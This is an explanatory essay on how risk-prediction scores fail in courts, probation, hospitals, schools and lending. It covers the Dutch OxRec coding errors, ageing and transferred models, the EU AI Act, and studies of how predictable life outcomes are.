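The two explanations conflict most directly over bail. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people before trial as well as at sentencing. If so, the New York bail simulation counted some deliberate leniency as error. Angelova and colleagues checked for this in the city they studied, where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They got similar results when they compared defendants of similar age, race, education and charge, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Leniency towards the young therefore cannot explain much of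 the judges' poor performance there, though judges could have had other aims that the records don't show.

Courts could learn more by asking judges what they believe. Before seeing the score, a judge would write down the defendant's chance of reoffending, then revise it after seeing the score, and finally give a decision and the main reason for it. Take a group of 20-year-olds whom the score gives a 40% risk and whom the judge releases:

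| Judge's estimate | Share who reoffend | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | The judge accepted the risk for another reason, such as their youth |
| 15% | 40% | The judge ignored good advice |
| 15% | 15% | The judge knew something that the score did not |

Judges might adjust their risk estimates to justify decisions they had already made, so collecting the first estimate before the lawyers argue about release would help. A court could also randomly vary whether judges see a probability, a recommendation, both or neither. If the recommendation changed decisions but the probability did not, judges would probably be using the advice to protect themselves from blame rather than learning from it.

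Measuring whether decisions improve would be much harder. Assuming judges are wrong about 30% of the time, and scores again change only 5.6% of decisions and are right in 60% of those, a trial would need more than 50,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Recording judges' reasons takes little effort by comparison. Virginia requires judges to explain in writing why they sentence outside the guidelines, but not why they ignore a recommendation for diversion if they stay within the usual range.

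## What goes wrong when a score is moved, ages or is coded wrongly

A risk score can go wrong after an agency adopts it, even if its developers did good work. From 2018 the Dutch probation services used a score called OxRec with two of its formulas swapped, and they didn't find out until government inspectors examined the software in 2025. The mistake was easy to prevent, but other agencies in the Netherlands and the United States have made similar ones, so it is unwise to assume that public bodies maintain their scores unless required to.

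### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at Oxford University published it in 2016, after fitting it to data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers apply it to a broader group that includes suspects and people who have never been to prison. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security.

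Before adopting OxRec, the probation services asked its developers to test it on Dutch records. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation for two years. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. OxRec also greatly overestimated how many people in the Dutch sample would reoffend, so the developers multiplied every prediction by a constant so that the average matched the actual reoffending rate.

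This kind of recalibration leaves the weight of each fact as it was. Suppose half of a group misuse drugs, and drug misuse is a weaker sign of reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden (the numbers are invented):

| | Swedish model | After recalibration | True Dutch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse drugs | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Do not misuse drugs | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Average | 45% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

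The average is now correct, but the tool overstates risk by ten points for one half and understates it by ten for the other. Retraining the tool, by estimating all its weights again from Dutch cases, would correct both errors. The services could have used the records from the developers' test or those they collected after 2018, but they never retrained it.

Definitions also differ for 11 of the 13 facts that the Dutch version uses. In Sweden, a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's children. A Dutch parent at home therefore gets a weight that the model learned from paid workers. Fazel and colleagues thought these differences might partly explain why the tool did worse in the Netherlands.

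The original tool also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The services dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Instead, the tool gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, so the tool scores everyone as if they did not have it and understates the risk of people who do.

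Moving a score to another country need not damage it this much. Some of the same researchers tested OxRec on 1,770 people released from prison in England and found an AUC of 0.71 for violent reoffending (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*). This group at least resembled the Swedes in that everyone had been in prison.

### Three mistakes in the software

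The Inspectorate compared the probation services' program with the published model and found three mistakes, all dating from 2018:

- The program used the formula for detained people on those who had not been detained, and the other way round. This made the risk of detained people look too low and that of everyone else too high.
- It classed people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, they then got the formula for detained people, which was the right one, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
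- The weight for drug misuse in general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this type of model a weight *w* multiplies the rate of reoffending by e<sup>*w*</sup>, so drug misuse raised the rate by 67% instead of 77%.

The Inspectorate calculated scores with and without the coding mistakes and the two missing facts to see how much they mattered. In OxRec, a risk of general reoffending counts as low if it is under 30% and high if it is over 50%. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

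| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| As the developers intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are percentages of possible answer combinations, not of people. An appendix to the report explains that the Inspectorate ran the calculation once for each possible combination, about 2.9 million in all, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. If the 21% of combinations with the wrong category described half the people whom officers assess, half of the people assessed would have had the wrong category.

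Official statements soon omitted the distinction. In a press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectorate itself wrote that the risk had been wrong in about a quarter of recommendations, and ministers told parliament that the figures were shares of cases.

Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. Three of OxRec's four bands for time in detention cover six months or longer, so long detentions probably make up most of the combinations. The swap lowered scores in those bands. If most of the people officers assess have spent little or no time in detention, scores may have been too high more often than too low.

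This calculation also counts a category as "correct" whenever it matches the one the developers' model would have given. It does not account for the changed definitions or the age of the Swedish data, and OxRec would still have been wrong about many people even if it had been coded perfectly.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The mistakes were small enough to look plausible. Scores for general reoffending that were too low were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, and those that were too high by 6.2. An officer who saw 34% instead of 39% had no reason to suspect an error. The screen did not show how much each fact had contributed to the score, and officers often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend.

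Officers' own judgement might have exposed the problem if they had recorded it before the score could influence them. Instead, they saw the score and immediately entered their final assessment, which matched OxRec's category 78% of the time. A training podcast suggested that officers who disagreed with the score could check whether it was a point or two short of the next category and adjust their judgement accordingly.

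Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands, and none had made one person or committee responsible for the algorithms. They had too few software tests to catch the swap and didn't validate OxRec again after launch.

They did get one warning about a different problem in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation services and the minister replied that the tool did not use ethnicity, and the services took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. A proper audit in response might have found the swapped formulas five years earlier.

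A routine calibration check would have been enough to reveal the error. Suppose the services had followed 1,000 detained people to whom OxRec gave a 30% risk. The share who reoffend would typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so if 35% had reoffended, the error would have been hard to miss. Using one-year forecasts, and with tens of thousands of assessments a year, the services could have run this check by about 2020.

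### The pause and its uncertain consequences

In July 2025 the Inspectorate told the probation services what it had found. They corrected the swap that autumn but went on using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the junior justice minister, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that pausing its use earlier would have been irresponsible, because so many officers first needed new working arrangements. This shows how much the services had come to depend on the score, although they described it as only a "mirror" for officers' judgement.

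Officers now assess risk without OxRec, using a structured questionnaire and measures such as a second opinion from a colleague. The services intend to bring the tool back once they have fixed it. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December.

Nobody knows how many people the mistakes harmed. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged in an internal note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that probation advice influences decisions about pretrial detention and sentences. But in its formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), it said that nobody could establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice without the mistakes, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed.

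That is true of any single case, but the overall effect may be measurable. If the services kept officers' answers, they could recalculate the scores and count how many people were placed in the wrong category. The repair in autumn 2025 also created a natural experiment. Several months before the pause, it raised the scores of people in long detention and lowered those of people who had not been detained. If officers' assessments of each group then moved in the same direction as its scores, the scores had been influencing those assessments.

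### Other scores that moved or aged

When a tool is used in a place with a much lower base rate, its flags can be right much less often. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used the Public Safety Assessment, whose points are the same everywhere. In 2019 the county's chief judge reported that only 0.6% of felony defendants released before trial had been charged with a new violent crime. A violence flag that is right about 11% of the time at a base rate of 3% would be right only about 2% of the time at 0.6%, even if the tool told people apart just as well. The judge used a narrow definition of violence that left out domestic battery, for instance, so the flag was probably right somewhat more often than that. A county with so little violence can still decide that a flag is not a reason to detain someone.

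American federal prisons made coding errors with PATTERN, a risk score that the Justice Department introduced in 2019. A prisoner's PATTERN category helps determine whether he can use credits to leave prison early. A review that the department published in December 2021 found errors in how the prisons were applying the tool, and NPR reported the following month that about 14,000 prisoners had been put in the wrong category. The review also found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of reoffending for some racial groups. But these problems came to light within about two years, because the law that created the tool requires the department to review it every year.

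Regular reviews can be delayed, however. Dutch police score young people they question as suspects with Preselect Recidive, a tool from 2013 that helps the authorities decide who needs a fuller assessment. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) wrote to parliament that it validates such tools about every five years. It began validating Preselect Recidive in 2019, but trouble getting data delayed the results until 2023. The results showed that the tool predicted somewhat less well than before. In early 2025 the ministry was still using the old model and planned to replace it by the end of the year.

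Some local authorities had also used the scores for purposes they were not meant for, and the police have since taken steps to stop this. The ministry asked the developers to look again at facts whose use might be discriminatory, such as how often police had recorded a young person's housemates as suspects.

The ministry said it kept the old model because even the weakened version predicted better than a professional alone. That is plausible, given the research comparing tools with unaided judgement. But an agency could make the same argument for almost any ageing score, and it is little help in deciding how far a score may decline before it should be withdrawn. It would be more useful to set a minimum standard in advance, such as withdrawing a tool if its predicted rates are off by more than a few percentage points.

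### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when justice agencies use it to predict reoffending. Agencies and developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight, and make sure the system is accurate and robust. If the probation services had done all this for OxRec, they would probably have found the swap. The Inspectorate decided that the Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone did not apply to OxRec, because an officer makes the final assessment.

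These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like this one, the National Law Review reported that month. Public bodies have longer for systems they already use. The Inspectorate gave OxRec's deadline as 2 August 2030, though it wrote before the amendment. Public bodies can lose this extra time if they significantly change a system's design. Retraining OxRec, as the Inspectorate recommends, might therefore bring the duties forward by more than two years, which gives agencies a reason not to update old models.

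It is also unclear whether the Act covers OxRec. The probation services said it was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("what falls under the AI Act"), reject that argument because the Act does not require continuous learning. They think the harder question is whether the system "infers" how to produce its output. OxRec's developers chose which facts to include, and a statistical method from the 1970s then set the weight of each. The European Commission's guidelines suggest this counts as inferring, but they are not binding.

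Counting OxRec as AI might also bring in much of the ordinary statistics that schools, banks and hospitals use, but excluding it would leave people unprotected from exactly the kind of score the Act lists as high-risk. The Inspectorate exempted three points-based tools for sex offenders on the grounds that people had devised their rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing, because those tools also rest on statistical research. The EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide. Meanwhile, an agency could avoid the Act by having staff add up the points on paper, although an outdated weight does just as much harm when the score is worked out by hand.

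### Bad luck or bad incentives

Known methods can fix every fault in OxRec. Programmers can test software against worked examples from the published model, and analysts can compare predictions with outcomes every year and retrain the model when the two diverge. None of this requires better data or a breakthrough in forecasting. In this respect, the Dutch case supports defenders of risk scores, who blame poor results on how institutions use them.

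Agencies have weak incentives to check their scores. People rarely complain about a wrong score because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Checking also costs money and may force the agency to stop using a tool its staff rely on. The probation services took seven months to pause OxRec after learning that it had never worked as intended.

These cases can't show how common such failures are, because a well-maintained score seldom makes news. In the Dutch services, the Inspectorate found no coding mistakes in the three tools for sex offenders, which add up whole points that officers can see. But it found that two of them had never been validated on Dutch offenders. On the main one, "high" risk starts at 19.6%, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, but officers see only the label, not the percentage.

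An inspectorate could get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of the scores that public bodies use. Until then, it is sensible to assume that a score nobody has checked since its launch may be wrong. A court could reasonably ask for the date and results of the last local validation before giving a score any weight.

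## Whether the failures extend to other predictions about people

Like forecasts of reoffending, forecasts of how people's lives will turn out years ahead are usually only a little better than a formula based on a few facts. Hospitals, schools and lenders run into some of the same problems as courts when they predict what people will do or need. Their forecasts tend to be more useful when the event is near in time, the records measure what matters and somebody can act on the warning.

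### Six outcomes and 160 teams

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used an American survey that has followed thousands of families since they had a child around 2000. The organizers gave outside researchers 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and asked the researchers to predict the same outcomes for the others. They received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

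The organisers scored the entries by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecasts) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0, and a perfect forecast gives 1. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports top scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades, 0.06 for the child's perseverance, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training. Even with an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average.

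The organisers had also built a simple benchmark from four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome (or something close to it) when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse.

Although the teams used very different methods, their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and averaging them barely helped. Every team predicted most families fairly well but missed the same few. Those were mostly the unusual cases an agency would most want to find, such as children with very high or low grades and families who were evicted.

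The low R² values for rare events partly reflect the events' rarity. Suppose the risk scores of people who do and don't experience an event follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.70, typical of recidivism tools, then corresponds to an R² of about 0.11 when a third of people reoffend, but only about 0.03 when the event happens to 5% of people. So if about 5% of the families were evicted, the best team may have ranked them by risk at least as well as COMPAS ranks defendants. The Challenge suggests that other life outcomes are about as hard to predict as reoffending, but not that they are harder.

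The organisers also don't seem to have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The exceptions were mostly things that persist, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

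For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues compared the chosen model with a regression that used a single fact. The chosen model's median gain in R² was 0.01. Its gain for height at 15 was 0.29, but a regression that used two facts, the child's sex and height at nine, predicted height about as well as the chosen model did.

A six-year forecast is harder than many that agencies make, because agencies often look only weeks or months ahead and may have far more past cases to learn from. But an agency has to apply its model to people in later years, when conditions may have changed, whereas Cantrell and colleagues tested their models on children from the same cohort.

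### Why the best model was wrong

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know which children these were.

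They divide the error of any forecast into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose four children have identical records but later earn grade averages of 2, 2, 4 and 4. The true average is 3, but the model predicts 2.5 for each. The mean squared error is 1.25, and a better algorithm could remove only the 0.25 that is learning error, because the other 1 is irreducible.

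Four children (with changed names) show what kinds of information were missing:

| Child | Predicted grades | Actual grades | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the period the data covered |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He moved his online schooling to the basement and played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt helped to support her |
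| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had said she was "not very close" to her mother, but not how bad things were |

No survey could have captured the events involving Bella's father and Charles's basement, because both happened after the children turned nine. Questions about Lola's relatives and a stronger answer choice for Hennessey could have been included in a longer survey.

Asking more questions can reduce irreducible error, but it can also increase learning error unless the number of families grows too. A model that uses 1,000 facts and every pair of them has 500,500 weights to estimate, and the Challenge provided only 2,121 families for training.

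Interviews like these can make the outcomes seem easier to explain than they were. With hindsight, a researcher can find a plausible reason for almost any child's grades, but another child might have kept up at school after a parent's death. The interviews therefore show what kinds of facts the forecasts lacked, but not how much each would have improved them. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that seemed likely to help much. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), the published version of their paper, concludes that people should expect unpredictability in many such tasks. The working paper suggests two exceptions: outcomes that closely follow their own past values, and forecasts over very short periods, such as a day.

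### Models trained on whole populations

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, argued that richer data would improve such predictions. They used Danish registers covering about six million people to turn each person's jobs, income and diagnoses into a dated sequence. They trained life2vec, a type of model used for language, to process these sequences as if they were sentences. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and the researchers concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

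Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* shows that this figure is balanced accuracy, on which predicting that everyone survives scores 50%. The same figure would be unimpressive as ordinary accuracy, since most people under 65 survive any four-year period. On balanced accuracy, life tables scored 56%, logistic regression 64%, an older type of neural network 77.8% and life2vec 78.8%. The newer models of reoffending in Catalonia scored 70–71% on this measure, so early death seems somewhat easier to predict than a return to prison.

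Predicting which individuals will die is still hard. The supplement also reports life2vec's F1 score, which combines the share of deaths that the model flags with the share of its flags that are right. The score was 0.44, so if the model flagged 70% of the people who died, only about a third of its flags were right. The supplement warns against using the model to judge individuals, and Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job and "go to the Bahamas" because of its forecast.

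A Dutch contest compared the same approach with simpler methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, invited 147 researchers to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey, and others used government registers with about four million people to learn from. On the registers, a version of life2vec and a large language model both reached an F1 of 0.57, while ordinary boosted decision trees reached 0.59. Out of every 1,000 people, 150 had a child. The decision trees correctly identified 96 of them and wrongly predicted a child for about 80 others.

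The much smaller survey produced better forecasts, with an F1 of 0.76, though part of that advantage came from a higher birth rate in the sample. The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child and when. Forecasts based on that answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the entries did better. A court could not expect defendants to answer as honestly if it asked whether they planned to reoffend.

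Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance, which is rarely possible for life events. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. A model given everything except the luck reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 in the survey population. The best real forecast scored well below that, so missing information or imperfect methods must also have contributed, along with chance in other parts of life. Data on more people would not have helped much, because the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people.

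One recent model did much better than its rivals on a different task. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. They cut off each history at a random point and asked what would happen next and at what age. The table compares its results with those from Denmark and the Netherlands:

| Task | Measure | Best conventional rival | Sequence or language model |
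|---|---|---|---|
| Death within four years, Denmark | Balanced accuracy | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| A birth within three years, Dutch registers | F1 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Type of next life event, Germany | Share correct | 58.2% | 61.6% |
| Type of next event and age, Germany | Share correct | 15.0% | 35.3% |

The improvement in timing is large, but the model's task is easier than a parole board's. The model predicts which of about 20 types of event will come next, given that one will, and a few of these follow almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. A parole board needs to know whether one particular event will happen by a deadline. Researchers could test whether the gain carries over by giving the same kind of model dated court and prison histories.

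### Epic's sepsis alerts

Forecasts over hours or days should be easier, but a hospital can still choose a bad model. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, built a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

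Suppose the hospital sets the alert so that it flags a fifth of the patients who do not develop sepsis. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, 1,000 stays would look like this:

| AUC | Sepsis cases flagged, out of 70 | Wrong flags, out of 930 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, within Epic's range | 45 | 186 | 19% |
| 0.63, as found in Michigan | 25 | 186 | 12% |

With the weaker model, staff would respond to about eight alerts for each true case and still miss almost two thirds of the cases.

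Epic developed and tested its model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but part of the problem was what it counted as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to whether and when a patient had sepsis. Using billing codes to identify sepsis is the same mistake as using arrests to measure crime.

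The model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to later research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's test of the model, just as the Dutch probation services could not rely on a Swedish test.

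### When the target is wrong

The American company Optum sold a score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed why that was a mistake. According to Zhang and Coston's summary, the score was about equally well calibrated for predicting black and white patients' costs, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

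Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $6,000 because they have trouble getting to a doctor. (The numbers are invented.) A perfect forecast of costs would put the patient with better access first in the queue for help. No improvement in accuracy could fix this, but a health system could largely fix it by predicting illness instead of cost.

Child protection agencies face a subtler version of the problem. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff in the county around Pittsburgh decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff need to know how much danger a child would be in if they did nothing, but agency records cover what happened after they had investigated some families and helped them.

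In another invented example, an agency has 200 families whose records look alike. Staff investigated and helped 150 of them, and 15 of those came to the agency's attention again. Of the 50 they left alone, 20 came back. A model trained on all 200 would estimate the risk at 17.5%, but the risk without help is 40%. The agency could then turn away the families that benefit most from its help. Zhang and Coston describe one remedy, which is to train the model only on families that staff left alone. This works only if those families resembled the others in every way that affected the risk and that staff considered when deciding whom to help.

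New developers can easily repeat this mistake. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write code for such a tool without warning them about the problem. None of the six models they tested in August 2026 corrected for it in the child-welfare task, but newer models did so in 23% of their answers. With full instructions about what to estimate and how, the models got it right at least 99% of the time.

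The outcomes recorded in child protection also depend partly on what the agency does. If a high score prompts an investigation that leads to the removal of a child who would otherwise have stayed at home, the removal will look like a correct forecast. Records from outside the agency, such as hospital records of injuries, are a better test of whether the tool protects children.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

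From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to score their risk of not finishing high school. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department said the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But it did not tell schools how to act on the scores, nor did it systematically record how they responded.

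Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the state's dropout risk scores ranked pupils well, but they could not rule out that the scores had no effect on graduation. The state could also have decided where to send help almost as well by looking at which schools pupils attended, because high-risk pupils were concentrated in certain schools.

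In an invented example, 30 of 100 pupils in one school will drop out and five of 100 in another, and the state can pay for 100 mentors. Sending them all to the first school reaches 30 of the 35 future dropouts. Using risk scores to choose the riskiest pupils across both schools might reach 32. If mentoring prevents one in five of these dropouts, the scores add two graduates for every 500 mentors. The state would probably gain more by finding a better mentoring programme.

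*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues which suggests that other early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and failed courses. These outcomes come sooner than graduation, and a school can respond to a run of absences by calling the family. The review also points out that such a system doesn't need machine learning, since a simple rule about low grades could trigger the warning. The experiment therefore supports noticing trouble early and responding to it, but not necessarily using complex forecasts.

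### Where modest forecasts pay

Lenders have made money from scores for decades without being able to say who will default. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 50 of them would default. The lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,000 on each default. It has a score with an AUC of 0.70, and it refuses everyone above a cutoff that catches 46% of defaulters and 20% of other applicants:

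| | Lend to everyone | Use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 950 | 760 |
| Defaults | 50 | 27 |
| Profit | $45,000 | $49,000 |

(The sums are invented.) The lender refuses 190 people who would have repaid and 23 who would not. Its profit rises by 9%, even though only about one refusal in nine was right. A court that jailed people with this accuracy would do great harm, but the lender bears little of the harm its mistakes cause.

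Credit also suits prediction in other ways. Missed payments usually appear within months or a few years, the lender records every one, and past payments are a good guide to later ones. The lender can use the score to adjust the interest rate or the size of a loan instead of making a yes-or-no decision. But lenders share one problem with courts, in that they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

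AI systems have recently become about as good as strong human forecasters at predicting world events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

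These results do not imply that AI can now predict an individual's life. Elections and wars are covered by news reports, official statistics and published expert opinions, and a system that reads all of them quickly has an advantage in forecasting these events. Nobody publishes daily reports on whether a particular teenager is doing his schoolwork. Many contest questions also resolve within weeks or months, while a parole forecast may cover three years.

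The contests also rank forecasters against one another, so a system can win while being wrong about many questions. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, a better forecaster has less learning error but the same irreducible error, unless it gets new information. AI might do more for parole or child protection if it could read case notes that older tools ignore, as GPT-5 did with parole hearings.

### When to expect the same failure

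Wang and colleagues' seven flaws describe what can go wrong with any prediction used to decide about people. An agency considering a particular system also needs to know how likely it is to fail there. The cases suggest six things to check:

| Condition | Failure is more likely if | Epic's sepsis alerts | Wisconsin's dropout warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The event is years away | Hours or days | Three years or more |
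| Base rate | The event is rare | 7% of stays | Differs widely between schools |
| Proxy | The record measures something else | Billing codes, a poor match | Graduation records, a good match |
| Feedback | Responses alter the data, and nobody tracks them | Treatment affects outcomes, but hospitals record it | Help affects outcomes, and the state did not record it |
| Response | Nobody knows what would help | Prompt treatment | The state gave schools no guidance |
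| Method replaced | A simple method is already good | Staff's own suspicions and bedside checks | Knowing the school, or a rule about grades |

Failing one of these conditions does not always make a system useless. A long horizon and a rare event limit how accurate a forecast can be, but a modest forecast may still justify cheap help. A poor proxy or feedback can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, and an agency can often fix this by changing what it measures. The last two conditions determine how much good even an accurate forecast can do. If the old and new methods flag the same number of people,

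extra cases prevented = (*H*<sub>new</sub> − *H*<sub>old</sub>) × *e*

Here *H* is the number of flagged people who would otherwise come to harm, and *e* is the share of them the response saves. If the response does not work, *e* is zero and the forecast prevents no harm. If a simple method already finds nearly the same people, the difference in brackets is close to zero. Salganik and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to compare a complex model with simple ones and with experts before using it.

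Sepsis alerts look promising on this test, even though Epic's model did badly. They predict an event that is close in time and that doctors can treat. The model's main faults were its definition of sepsis and the lack of local checks, and a hospital can correct both. But a model could still find more or fewer cases than existing practice does. If nurses' usual checks found 30 of the 70 cases with about as many flags as the model, a model with an AUC of 0.63 would find five fewer than the nurses, and one with an AUC of 0.80 would find 15 more. A hospital could run the model silently for a few months, as police did in the Los Angeles forecasting trials, and count how many cases it flags before staff suspect them.

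Wisconsin's dropout warnings do worse, although their proxy was better than Epic's. They predicted outcomes years ahead, the state had a simpler way to direct help, and nobody knew what the help achieved. A more accurate model would have changed none of this. The state could have started by offering a tutoring or mentoring programme to randomly selected schools among those with the most dropouts. If the programme worked, the state could have tested whether using individual scores to select pupils was better than relying on teachers.
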